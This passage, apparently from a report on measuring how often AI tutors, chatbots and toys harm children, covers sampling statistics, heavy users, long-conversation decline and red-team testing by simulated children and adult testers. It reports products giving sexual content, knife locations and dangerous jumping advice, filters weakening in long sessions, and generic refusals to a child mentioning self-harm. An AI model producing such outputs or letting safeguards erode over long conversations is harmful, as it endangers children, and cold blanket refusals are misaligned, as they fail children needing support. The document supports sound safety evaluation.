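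Different prompts can also be too similar to count as independent tests. A tester might write "My friend dared me to try this, is it safe?" and replace "this" with 25 different dares. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and ρ at 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29 percent of the number of prompts. Kaur reviewed nine documents from AI developers, and none reports how strongly its results are correlated.

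Repeated grading has the same weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models rate each item ten times. On the VerifyBench test set, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, so a company learns little more from having one AI model grade an item ten times than from having it grade the item once.

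A comparison of two models, such as an old and a new tutor, is more precise when both answer the same prompts, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. *Who Gets Named* therefore makes no design-effect correction when it compares models. The company should reuse its prompts to check whether an update made the tutor worse, even though it needs fresh ones to certify the result.

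### One hundred heavy users among 10,000 children

Suppose 10,000 children use the tutor. Of these, 9,900 each have 10 conversations a month, and 1 in 100,000 of their conversations is harmful. The other 100 each have 300 conversations a month, and 1 in 100 of their conversations is harmful, perhaps because these children confide in the tutor when they are upset.

In a month, the light users have 99,000 conversations, of which about one is harmful. The heavy users have 30,000, of which about 300 are harmful. The rate over all conversations is 301 in 129,000, or 0.23 percent.

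The company chooses 3,000 children at random and tests one conversation from each. About 30 of the children are heavy users, and their 30 conversations contain 0.3 harmful ones on average. The test therefore has a 72 percent chance of finding no harmful conversations. If it finds none, the company would announce a harm rate below 0.1 percent, when the true rate over all conversations is more than twice that.

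The company measured a different rate from the one it announced. Sampling one conversation from each of many randomly chosen children estimates the average child's risk per conversation, which is only 0.011 percent. Heavy users are 1 percent of the children but have 23 percent of the conversations. If the company had drawn 3,000 conversations at random from its logs, it would have expected to find about seven harmful ones, with about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding none.

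Neither figure shows the risk to heavy users. A heavy user has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of at least one harmful conversation in a month, compared with 0.01 percent for a light user. Heavy users average three harmful conversations each per month.

### How concentrated children's use is

Real use is at least as uneven as in this example. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) measured use on the devices of 6,488 American children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed a monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 2,072 of them used an AI app. The median user spent 0.18 minutes (11 seconds) a day on AI, and the mean was 2.37 minutes. The heaviest user averaged 172.5 minutes a day, 73 times the mean.

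Those times are probably too low, because for most apps the researchers counted only time spent typing. The data are also from early 2025 or earlier, and from families that pay to monitor their children. But these limitations are unlikely to explain why the mean is 13 times the median.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) analysed what 3,363 young users of the same monitoring app typed into AI apps between January and September 2025. The unit of analysis was an app-day, meaning everything one child typed into one app on one day. The median app-day had 6 messages, the mean was 44.5 and the maximum was 2,865. Half the children used AI on four days or fewer, while one used it on 247 of the 273 days.

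The usual design-effect formula can be badly wrong for data like these. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average cluster size for m when clusters are unequal. The average child in this study had 12.6 app-days. But heavy users supply most of the data, so an app-day picked at random came from a child with about 62 app-days on average, and 62 is the correct value of m for an average over all app-days. If ρ were 0.1, the study's 42,355 app-days would be equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. Using 12.6 for m would give nearly 20,000.

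Children also typed more on days with riskier subjects, with the highest word counts on days that included violence, followed by sexual role-play and romantic role-play. The violence category also includes fictional acts, such as a punch in a made-up story. Just 544 children, or 16 percent, accounted for all 6,393 app-days that included sexual role-play. The researchers saw only what children typed, so these figures show how often risky situations arose, not how often the apps gave harmful responses.

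Tests with recruited participants can hide this concentration. In a four-week trial with adults, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) recorded an average of 5.32 minutes of ChatGPT use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes, only about five times as much. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants were told to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and that most aimed for that minimum. A company that asks every child in a trial to use its tutor for ten minutes a day will likewise see much more even use than it will after launch.

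The same paper reports that the heaviest users in the trial socialised less by the end and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers didn't assign people to heavy use, so those who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

News reports also link harm to prolonged use. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed 71 articles. Of the 29 that indicated how long the person had used the chatbot, 23 described months of use. All ten reports about Character.AI involved minors. These reports are weak evidence about risk, because journalists choose dramatic cases and nobody counted the heavy users who came to no harm.

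The most detailed public account of one child's use comes from a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that he went from a few dozen ChatGPT chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The original complaint, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April.

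OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also cited his statement that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT. No court had resolved the wider dispute by August 2026, when a San Francisco judge was still appointing lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

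If the alleged counts are right, and a "chat" means a message, he sent as many messages in a day as a typical young user sends in 50 days of use. The two sides' numbers could both be correct. Thousands of messages could include more than 100 referrals to help and some very dangerous responses, and an average over all of them would reveal little about the worst responses.

### Whether safety weakens as conversations get longer

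Heavy users face an even higher risk if the tutor gets worse as a conversation goes on. Suppose each of the first 50 responses in a conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, and each later one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A test of 3,000 conversations with ten responses each would find no harmful responses 74 percent of the time. Yet a child who had one 150-response conversation would have nearly a 10 percent chance of receiving a harmful response.

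*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests whether models decline in this way. Its benchmark, KIDBench, covers children aged 7 to 11 and has 500 single prompts and 100 scenarios for longer conversations. In one scenario, a child has heard older pupils use an unfamiliar phrase and keeps asking innocent questions that push the chatbot towards an explanation unsuitable for the child's age.

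An AI model plays the child and asks five questions, and the model under test answers each one. A third model rates every answer from 1 to 5 on content safety, fit to the child's age, emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting. The quality score is the average of these five ratings. The researchers tested 12 models, both with and without telling them the child's age.

The largest "peak drop" was 0.959 points on the five-point scale. Peak drop is the first response's score minus the lowest score among the next four, averaged over conversations. It tends to exaggerate the decline, because the lowest of four scores will usually be below the first even if quality only fluctuates at random.

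The average change per response is a better measure, and it also shows a decline in several models. Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, lost 0.22 points per response when given the child's age, or about 0.9 points from the first response to the fifth. A larger model, Llama 3.3-70B, lost almost as much. On self-harm it lost 0.52 points per response, or about two points over a conversation, although that estimate is based on only ten scenarios. Giving the models the child's age raised their scores but didn't significantly slow the decline.

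Other models hardly declined. The scores of GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4-31B changed by about 0.04 points per response or less, and the last two improved slightly when they weren't told the child's age. Long conversations don't always make a model less safe, so the tutor's maker has to test its own product.

A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful content. Arif and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to generic refusals and a loss of warmth. For Llama 3.2-3B, the emotional support score fell nearly three times as fast as the content safety score. There were exceptions, such as Qwen 3-8B, whose content safety score fell faster than any other when it wasn't given the child's age. Whether a cold refusal counts as harm depends on the company's definition. A ten-year-old who mentions self-harm and gets only "I can't help with that" has arguably received a harmful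 response.

Five responses is also a short conversation, close to the median of six messages per app-day in the study of what children typed but far below the mean of 44.5. KIDBench therefore can't show what happens after 100 exchanges, and PIRG's tests of toys suggest that filters can weaken over a longer session.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to cause failures. The result is reassuring evidence that safety doesn't generally collapse in long conversations. But OpenAI didn't report how many conversations it tested or how long they were, so nobody outside the company can compute a bound on the failure rate.

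In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm, and by 16 percent for harm to others. It gave no rates before or after, so these figures don't show how often ChatGPT still fails. If "improved by 50 percent" means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share can't have been above 67 percent before. In that case, the 2026 test must have been much harder than the 2025 one, or have defined a safe response more strictly.

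Under the 2026 safeguards, ChatGPT also keeps short notes about earlier signs of danger for a limited time and uses them in later conversations. OpenAI reported improvements of 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others in scenarios that spread the risk over several conversations. To check this safeguard, testers need to run a series of conversations on each account and treat the account as a cluster.

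Testers can also find out why heavy users have a higher harm rate. These children may raise harder subjects, or the tutor may respond worse late in a long conversation. To tell which, a tester can send the same difficult message at the start of a conversation, after 50 exchanges and after 200, and compare the responses. If the responses get worse as the conversation goes on, the company could fix much of the problem by limiting conversation length.

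### Choosing which children and conversations to test

The right sample depends on the claim. For the 10,000 children in the heavy-user example, four reasonable claims need four different samples:

| Claim about harm | What to sample | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | Conversations at random from the logs | 0.23% |
| Risk per conversation for the average child | One conversation from each of many random children | 0.011% |
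| Share of children harmed in a month | Random children, with all their conversations that month | 0.96% |
| Share of heavy users harmed in a month | Random heavy users, with all their conversations that month | 95% |

The last two are the hardest to measure. To show that fewer than 1 in 100 heavy users has a harmful conversation in a month, the company would need to check 299 heavy users' conversations for a month and find no harmful ones. At 300 conversations each, that is 89,700 conversations. The company would be reading everything those children wrote that month, so it would need consent and strong privacy protections.

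A random sample would need about 29,900 children to include 299 heavy users. The company should instead use its logs to identify heavy users and sample more of them. If it tested 1,500 conversations from heavy users and 1,500 from light users, it would expect to find about 15 harmful conversations, almost all from heavy users.

Dividing 15 by 3,000 would give 0.5 percent, twice the true rate, because the sample contains far too many heavy users. The company corrects for this by multiplying each group's harm rate by the group's share of all conversations, 23 percent for heavy users and 77 percent for light users, and adding the two products, which gives 0.23 percent. The standard error is 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.09 for 3,000 conversations drawn at random, so oversampling heavy users makes the overall estimate more precise and also estimates their own rate.

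A single weighted average would still hide the difference between the groups, so the company should publish the harm rate for each level of use. It should set the cutoffs between levels before the test, for example at 20 and 100 conversations a month. Otherwise it could merge the heavy users with a larger group until their rate looked acceptable. It should also name the worst-affected group and give the upper bound on its harm rate, so that parents of children in that group know how high the risk could be. If the test included only 30 heavy users and found no harm among them, the upper bound for heavy users would be about 10 percent.

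## Whether the test conversations resemble children's use

Before the tutor goes on sale, there are no customer conversations to sample, so the company must write its own. Suppose it writes 3,000, of which 2,970 are about schoolwork and 30 are about feelings, and finds no harm in any of them. After launch, children talk about their feelings in 20 percent of conversations instead of 1 percent. If the tutor responds badly to 5 percent of those and never fails at schoolwork, its harm rate is 1 percent, ten times the limit the test seemed to support. With only 30 conversations about feelings, the test had a 21 percent chance of missing the problem.

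### When the test mix differs from real use

Finding no harm in one mix of conversations places no limit on the harm rate in another mix, unless some assumption links the two. Kaur shows this with the extreme case of a product that causes harm only in a kind of conversation that hardly ever comes up in the test but makes up nearly all real use. It would almost always pass the test, then cause harm in nearly every real conversation.

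One way to apply test results to real use is to bound how much the two mixes of conversations differ. If no kind of conversation is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most k times the rate in the test. Feelings come up 20 times as often in children's conversations as in the tutor's test, so with k at 20, an upper bound of 0.1 percent for the test mix becomes 2 percent for real use. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in real use, the company would need about 59,900 test conversations without harm, or about 5,990 if it improved the test mix until k was 2. If the test leaves out something that children do, k is infinite and no number of test conversations is enough.

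The cap also depends on the assumption that a test conversation about feelings is as likely to go wrong as a real one. But a lonely ten-year-old's misspelled half-sentences may be harder for the tutor to interpret than a scriptwriter's well-written paragraph.

To measure how far apart test prompts and real queries can be, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One similarity score was based on the words in each pair of prompts, and the other on their meanings as a language model represents them. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to each other, but 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries.

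That ratio of more than three to one may exaggerate the gap, since real queries cover so many subjects that they probably don't resemble each other much either. But Kaur also computed statistical distances between the whole collections, which avoid this problem, and still found that the benchmarks differed from the real queries. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a model that passes one may not pass even the other.

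The real queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison shows only that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use. The benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. The comparison also doesn't look at children separately. Children's questions to a tutor probably resemble the benchmarks even less than adults' queries do, though they could resemble them more.

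### Four sources of test conversations

Testers can write a fixed set of prompts, have an AI model play a child, pose as children themselves, or use real children's conversations.

| Source | What it can support | Main cost | Signs that it is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Comparisons between products, and proof that a failure exists | Very little once someone has written them | Products do much better on published prompts than on new ones of the same kind |
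| AI models playing children | The same, for whole conversations and in large numbers | Computing, and people to check the grading | Readers can tell the messages from real children's, or failure rates on the same subject differ |
| Adults posing as children | Proof of failures anywhere in the product, including voice, accounts and parental alerts | About 500 hours for 3,000 ten-minute conversations | A new tester can't reproduce the results |
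| Real children's conversations | An estimate of the harm rate in real use | Consent, privacy protection, and staff who can respond if a child is in danger | Children whose families agreed to take part use the product differently from others |

Fixed prompts are the easiest test to repeat because every product gets the same ones. For *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) adapted 200 adversarial prompts from existing collections, including HarmBench, for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. They point out that collections made for adults often contain extreme or political material that children are unlikely to ask about. Rewriting the prompts makes each one more realistic, but the mix still reflects what the researchers chose to include. If a model handled all 200 acceptably, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.5 percent for prompts like these, but that bound would not apply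 to the conversations children have with the tutor in a school week.

Published prompts also become less useful as tests over time, because companies can train their models on them. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some prompts secret, and that testers report how much worse a model does on kinds of attack that are new to it.

### AI models that play children

For every combination of risk and age range, KORA generates hundreds of short scenario ideas with the AI model GPT-4o and expands each into a full scenario. One AI model then plays the child and another grades the conversation. KORA keeps the mix of simulated children representative in demographics and vulnerability, but the mix of topics doesn't match real use. In the test of 11 apps, KORA ran four conversations per app for each of its 26 risks, regardless of how often children encounter that risk.

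The overall failure rate of 47 percent depends on this even split. An app that fails in 10 percent of conversations about half of the risks and 84 percent of conversations about the other half would score 47 percent in KORA's test. Its failure rate in children's risky conversations would be 17 percent if 90 percent of them were about the risks it handles well, and 77 percent if 90 percent were about the others. Its rate over all conversations would be lower in both cases, because most conversations probably involve none of the 26 risks.

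The failures also differ greatly in severity. KORA reports that one app walked a stressed student through the answers during a live exam, and that seven of the 11 apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. A parent worried about grooming learns little from a failure rate that also counts help with cheating.

Chance variation is a smaller problem for the overall rate. If the 1,144 conversations were independent, the 95 percent two-sided interval would be about 44 to 50 percent. If every app got the same 104 scenarios and results for the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3 across apps, the design effect would be 4 and the interval would widen to about 41 to 53 percent. For a single app that failed in 47 percent of its 104 conversations, the interval is 37 to 57 percent. The test can therefore distinguish a good app from a bad one, but not two apps with similar scores.

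Results for one risk in one app are far less certain. An app that fails in one of its four conversations could have a true failure rate anywhere from 0.6 to 81 percent. If all four are clean, the upper bound is still 53 percent, and that covers both age ranges together. If KORA divided the four evenly, each age range got two, which leaves a bound of 78 percent when both are clean. Pooling all 11 apps gives 44 conversations per risk, which would lower the bound to 6.6 percent if all were clean, but that bound applies to the average app, and a single app could fail much more often. KORA would need 29 clean conversations per risk in each app, or 8,294 in total, to bring every bound down to 10 percent. A test of that size seems affordable, since AI models play the child and do the grading.

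More conversations won't help if the simulated child is unrealistic. For KIDBench, Arif and colleagues had three people rate 100 of the simulated child's questions. They rated 70 percent as clearly childlike, 26 percent as having minor problems and 4 percent as not childlike. This is a useful check on individual messages, but it doesn't show whether the subjects, moods and lengths of the conversations match children's real use.

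In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) list features of children's speech that AI-written prompts may lack, such as spelling errors, odd phrasing, repetition and sudden changes of subject. They used an AI model to write their prompts and acknowledge that they didn't check them against real children's speech. They also revised each prompt up to 15 times, stopping if ChatGPT gave an inappropriate response. Prompts selected this way can't show how common failures are, and Ersoz and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate this.

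### Adults who pose as children

Human testers can adapt to each reply and try the whole product. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes researchers who adopt curious, vulnerable, provocative and other personas, using accounts registered to minors where possible. They write a new test plan for each product, based partly on examples of real conversations between children. A custom plan is more likely to find that product's weaknesses, but it makes failure rates hard to compare between products.

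Common Sense Media's ratings combine the severity of each harm with its likelihood, on a scale from "unlikely" to "expected". For the most severe harms, moving from "unlikely" to "infrequent" changes the rating from high risk to unacceptable. Testers choose the prompts, so their results can't show how often children would encounter a harm, and they have to judge that from other evidence. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its ratings rest on expert judgement rather than a formula.

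One of its standards is easier to test. It currently requires a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 59 disclosures, and the product would have to detect all of them. But the result would apply only to disclosures as clear as the ones the testers wrote. A product that detects 99 percent of clear disclosures and 60 percent of indirect ones would miss about one in five of children's disclosures if half were clear and half were indirect.

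Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers three AI toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Researchers spoke to the toys through accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13, using set questions and free play, and judged 27 percent of the outputs inappropriate for children. The assessment doesn't give the number of outputs, which readers would need to compute a confidence interval. The interval would run from 19 to 37 percent if there were 100 outputs, and from 24 to 30 percent if there were 1,000. The assessment also doesn't report separate results for the set questions and for free play, which is closer to how a child would use a toy.

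The assessment contrasts the 27 percent with a poll in which only 4 percent of parents whose children use AI toys reported that the toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. The comparison can't establish that, because the poll figure is a share of families and the test figure is a share of outputs. The poll figure is also unreliable, as 33 percent of parents were unsure. Still, if 27 percent of responses in ordinary play were inappropriate, and responses were independent, a child who heard 20 responses would have a 99.8 percent chance of hearing at least one inappropriate one. Plausible explanations for the low poll figure are that parents notice very little, that they have a looser standard than the testers, or that the test was harder than ordinary play.

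Adults who test toys also don't sound like children. Common Sense Media notes that voice recognition may perform differently with children whose speech is still developing. A toy that responds safely to an adult's clear sentence may mishear the same sentence from a four-year-old and respond to something else.

PIRG's tests show why session length matters. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the four toys PIRG tested in 2025 discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers had not brought up. According to Combs (2025), in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns*, the toy was FoloToy's Kumma bear, and these exchanges came in conversations of more than ten minutes. A test made up of five-minute conversations could easily have passed the toy.

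In 2026, PIRG tested seven toys. Two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's bunny, had filters that weakened in longer conversations, and both gave sexually explicit answers. Daily Voice reports that the panda also listed ten places to find household knives. Two toys in seven is 29 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4 to 71 percent. That interval would apply to the whole market only if PIRG had picked the toys at random. Calculating the rate of harm per conversation would require the number of conversations, which Daily Voice does not give.

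Kumma did better in 2026 and cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. How reassuring this is depends on how often the same testers would find a failure in an unsafe toy and how often they would find one in an acceptable toy. Kaur gives illustrative figures. If a test finds a failure in 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a clean result cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the figures are 90 and 85 percent, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third, because almost every model fails the test.

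Kaur therefore recommends a *positive control*, which means running the same test on a model known to have the fault. PIRG has something close to this, since its testers got explicit talk from Kumma in 2025 and from two other toys in 2026. They evidently know how to elicit this failure, so Kumma's clean result is good evidence that the bear has improved, though it doesn't provide a harm rate.

### Real children's conversations

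Only real conversations can show what children discuss and how often, but they are also the hardest to obtain. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information from a child under 13. The Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter complaining that sellers of AI toys reveal little about how they collect, send, keep and use children's data. The letter also cites PIRG's finding that some toys failed to get the consent COPPA requires. A company that recorded children without proper consent shouldn't be able to use the recordings as safety evidence.

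Many parents would refuse to have their children's conversations saved for a study. In a poll that Common Sense Media cites, 42 percent wanted AI toys to save no data, 27 percent would accept saved data if they could view and delete it, and 19 percent would accept it only if it stayed on the device. Families who agree to a study may differ from the rest. Suppose 30 percent agree, and an AI tutor's harm rate is 0.05 percent in their children's conversations but 0.2 percent in everyone else's. The true overall rate is then 0.155 percent, about three times the rate in the study, and a larger sample of willing families would not reduce this error.

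The company can look for this bias without reading anyone's messages by comparing how often children in the two groups use the tutor, how long their conversations last and how late at night they take place. Large differences are a warning, but similar figures don't prove that the groups have the same harm rate. Children who know that an adult may read their messages might also avoid the subjects that matter most.

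A sample of accounts registered to minors will miss children who gave a false age and so may be using the product without its protections for children. Records can also be incomplete. Common Sense Media found that some toys' transcripts for parents left out words without explanation, and that Miko 3 provided none.

Old conversations also have limited use in testing a new version of the tutor. The child's later messages respond to what the old version wrote, so they may make no sense after a different reply. The company can give the new version a real conversation up to some point and grade its next response. To test what happens after that, the company needs a simulated child or a real child using the new version.

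Children's conversations can still identify them after their names are removed. Ten of the 11 apps in KORA's test accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child, and real children may spread such details across many messages. The company could more safely withhold the conversations and publish counts by subject, age range and length, leaving out groups so small that they could identify a child. This would meet much of Herlin's request for anonymised usage data, and outside testers could use the counts to match their mix of test conversations to real use.

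### Hard tests and easy tests

A hard test can prove that a failure exists without showing how often children encounter it. Common Sense Media reports that when a tester using an eight-year-old's account asked Miko 3 where else to jump from, the toy's suggestions included "your roof, or a window". Retailers have acted on this kind of proof. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys that a watchdog's report had flagged.

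A test made up mostly of easy conversations can miss a serious failure, even if it matches how children use the product. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an AI tutor's conversations involves a child in distress, and the tutor responds badly to half of those. Its overall harm rate is 1 in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 real conversations would contain no harmful responses 61 percent of the time. Ten test conversations with a distressed child would contain at least one 99.9 percent of the time. But those ten wouldn't show how often distress comes up in real use. If it were a hundred times rarer, the overall harm rate would be 1 in 200,000, and the test results would look the same.

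If the test conversations were at least as likely to cause failures as children's own, the upper bound on harm from a clean test result would also hold for real use. But it is hard to know which conversations are difficult for a particular product. KORA found that most apps handled explicit subjects well and failed more often on subtle ones, such as grooming and a child's growing attachment to the app. A company that tested its tutor on thousands of blunt requests for sexual content, assuming they were a severe test, could therefore have used conversations less likely to cause failures than a lonely child's ordinary ones.

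### When companies call a test unrepresentative

Companies can object that testers ask questions no child would ask, or keep pushing until the product fails. OpenAI has made a related point about its own difficult tests, saying that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Toy makers have tended to promise improvements. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, neither Curio nor Miko disputed that the tests were realistic. Curio said it was working to address any concerns after PIRG's earlier findings, and Miko said it used its own conversational model and was always expanding its internal testing and strengthening its filters.

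The objection has some support from research on other products. *PQR* (2026) describes a method for generating queries that sound like real shoppers' but make AI shopping assistants fail. Realistic queries often drew unhelpful answers, but unsafe answers came more often from adversarial or unnatural queries. If children's products behave the same way, a test full of unnatural prompts will overstate the rate of harm. However, *PQR* also found realistic queries that led to unsafe answers. Shoppers are also a poor guide to children, who may ask a toy about matches out of curiosity.

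The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat KORA's 47 percent or Common Sense Media's 27 percent as the rate of harm in daily use, but it doesn't justify dismissing the failures themselves. Kumma raised sexual ideas that its testers had not mentioned, and a child who likes jumping off a bunk bed might well ask a toy where else to jump. If a failure occurs only after an hour of determined prompting in adult language, the company has a stronger case for discounting it, and can support that case by publishing the conversation.

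Companies are also best placed to settle this question, because they can count how often children have the disputed kinds of conversation. Suppose a chatbot fails in 47 percent of a tester's risky conversations, and its maker shows that only 1 in 10,000 of children's conversations is of that kind. If the real conversations go wrong as often as the simulated ones, the harm rate is about 1 in 21,000 conversations. If the company argues that the true rate is lower because the real conversations are easier, it would need to grade a random sample of them and publish the number graded, the number that failed and its definition of harm.

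## Measuring failures too rare for plain random testing

For the gravest harms, the random sample needed is too large to be practical. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company needs almost 300,000 conversations without a failure, and people can't grade that many every time the company updates the tutor. Other methods require far less grading. Some add information from a classifier or from the model itself, and some assume something that a random sample would have tested.

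### Sorting conversations before people grade them

Suppose the tutor has been released and children have a million conversations with it in a month. A classifier, a program that takes little compute to run, scores every conversation for signs of harm and flags 10,000. People grade a random 2,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 3,000 of the rest. They find 20 harmful conversations in the first group and none in the second.

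The sample overrepresents flagged conversations, so the company weights each group's harm rate by its share of all conversations, as it would after oversampling heavy users. This gives 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.01 percent, which is 100 harmful conversations a month. If that is the true rate, a plain random sample of 5,000 would contain no harmful conversations 61 percent of the time, so sorting made the harm much easier to find.

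The upper bound is less encouraging. Allowing each group a 2.5 percent chance of error gives these figures:

| Group | Conversations | Graded | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful per month | Upper bound per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 100 | 154 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,217 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 100 | 1,371 |

The unflagged group accounts for 89 percent of the bound, although graders found no harm in the 3,000 conversations they checked from it. The group is so large that a harm rate too low for that sample to rule out could still mean more than a thousand harmful conversations. To reduce the group's contribution to the bound to 100 conversations, graders would have to check about 36,500 unflagged conversations.

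A company would need separate evidence, such as seeded examples, to skip that work and assume that its classifier flags at least 80 percent of harmful conversations. The 5,000 gradings don't support that figure. Assuming it would lower the bound to about 180 a month, less than a seventh of what it was.

Pinterest uses a finer version of this method every day, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). A post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score. Every post has some chance of selection, and the system divides each result by that chance to undo the bias. In three policy areas, adding the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

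The drawback is that some items count for much more than others. In the tutor example, each graded unflagged conversation stands for 330 conversations and each flagged one for five. One harmful conversation among the 3,000 unflagged ones graded would have raised the estimate from 100 harmful conversations a month to 430. Dobi and colleagues warn that a few such items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare, so Pinterest's dashboards show the effective sample size. The tutor's 5,000 graded conversations have an effective sample size of about 3,060.

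How much sorting helps depends on how well it separates the groups. Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology* gives an example from opinion polling, in which 90 percent of people belong to a group with 5 percent support for something and the rest to a group with 50 percent support. Sampling each group in proportion to its size would reduce the variance of a 200-person poll by only about a fifth. A classifier can do much better if the 1 percent of conversations it flags contain most of the harm in question.

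### How social platforms report very rare violations

Social platforms have dealt with this problem for years. Facebook (2019) compared the prevalence of violating content to the concentration of an air pollutant, which testing stations estimate from samples. Prevalence counts what people saw, including posts that nobody had detected or reported.

Some violations are too rare for a useful estimate of their rate. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook policies that as few as 1 in 100,000 posts violated. With about 1,000 human labels a day for each policy, reviewers could go many days without finding a violation. For these policies, Facebook gave regulators an upper bound on the rate, at 97.5 percent confidence, instead of an estimate.

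The company computed its bounds by resampling the labelled posts, which gives far too low a bound when the sample contains no violations. Torabi and colleagues divided posts into five or ten groups by risk score, gave each group a weak prior, and combined the groups in proportion to their size. In simulations of a policy that 3 in 10,000 posts violated, the new bounds became reliable at about 20,000 labels. For a policy that 26 in 10,000 posts violated, they became reliable at 50,000 labels, while resampling needed at least 100,000.

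Part of the saving comes from the prior. For the tutor's two groups, the simpler of the paper's two methods gives an upper bound of about 0.07 percent, compared with 0.14 percent in the calculation above, from the same 5,000 gradings. The lower figure depends on the prior and on treating a lopsided distribution as symmetrical, so a retailer would be right to prefer the higher figure for a grave harm.

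Meta, Facebook's parent company, still publishes prevalence figures, now twice a year. The highlights of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) give ranges rather than upper limits for violations common enough to estimate. For example, nudity and sexual activity had a prevalence of 0.07 to 0.08 percent on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10 to 0.11 percent two quarters earlier.

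Such narrow ranges can give a false impression of certainty. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) explains that the figure for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent because Meta had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The two ranges don't overlap, yet users may have seen no more nudity than before. Meta also said in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports. It attributes the later fall on Facebook to better enforcement, but the new way of measuring could account for part of it.

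An upper limit also falls as the company grades more clean conversations, even if the product stays the same. The company should therefore publish the limit together with the number of conversations it graded.

### Drawing outputs from a model that fails more often

The methods so far need real conversations. *Importance sampling* can measure a rare failure before launch by making it common and then correcting for that. The tester builds an altered version of the model that fails more often and draws k outputs from it in response to one prompt. The estimate is

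estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

where the sum runs over the k outputs, h(x) is 1 if output x is harmful and 0 if it isn't, p(x) is the probability that the real model writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model writes it.

Suppose the tutor encourages a dangerous dare in 1 of 10,000 responses to a certain message, and the altered version does so in 1 of 10. Among 1,000 outputs from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. Each is a thousand times less likely to come from the real tutor, so each counts as 0.001. They add up to 0.1, and dividing by the 1,000 outputs gives the correct risk of 1 in 10,000. A thousand outputs from the real tutor would contain no failures 90 percent of the time.

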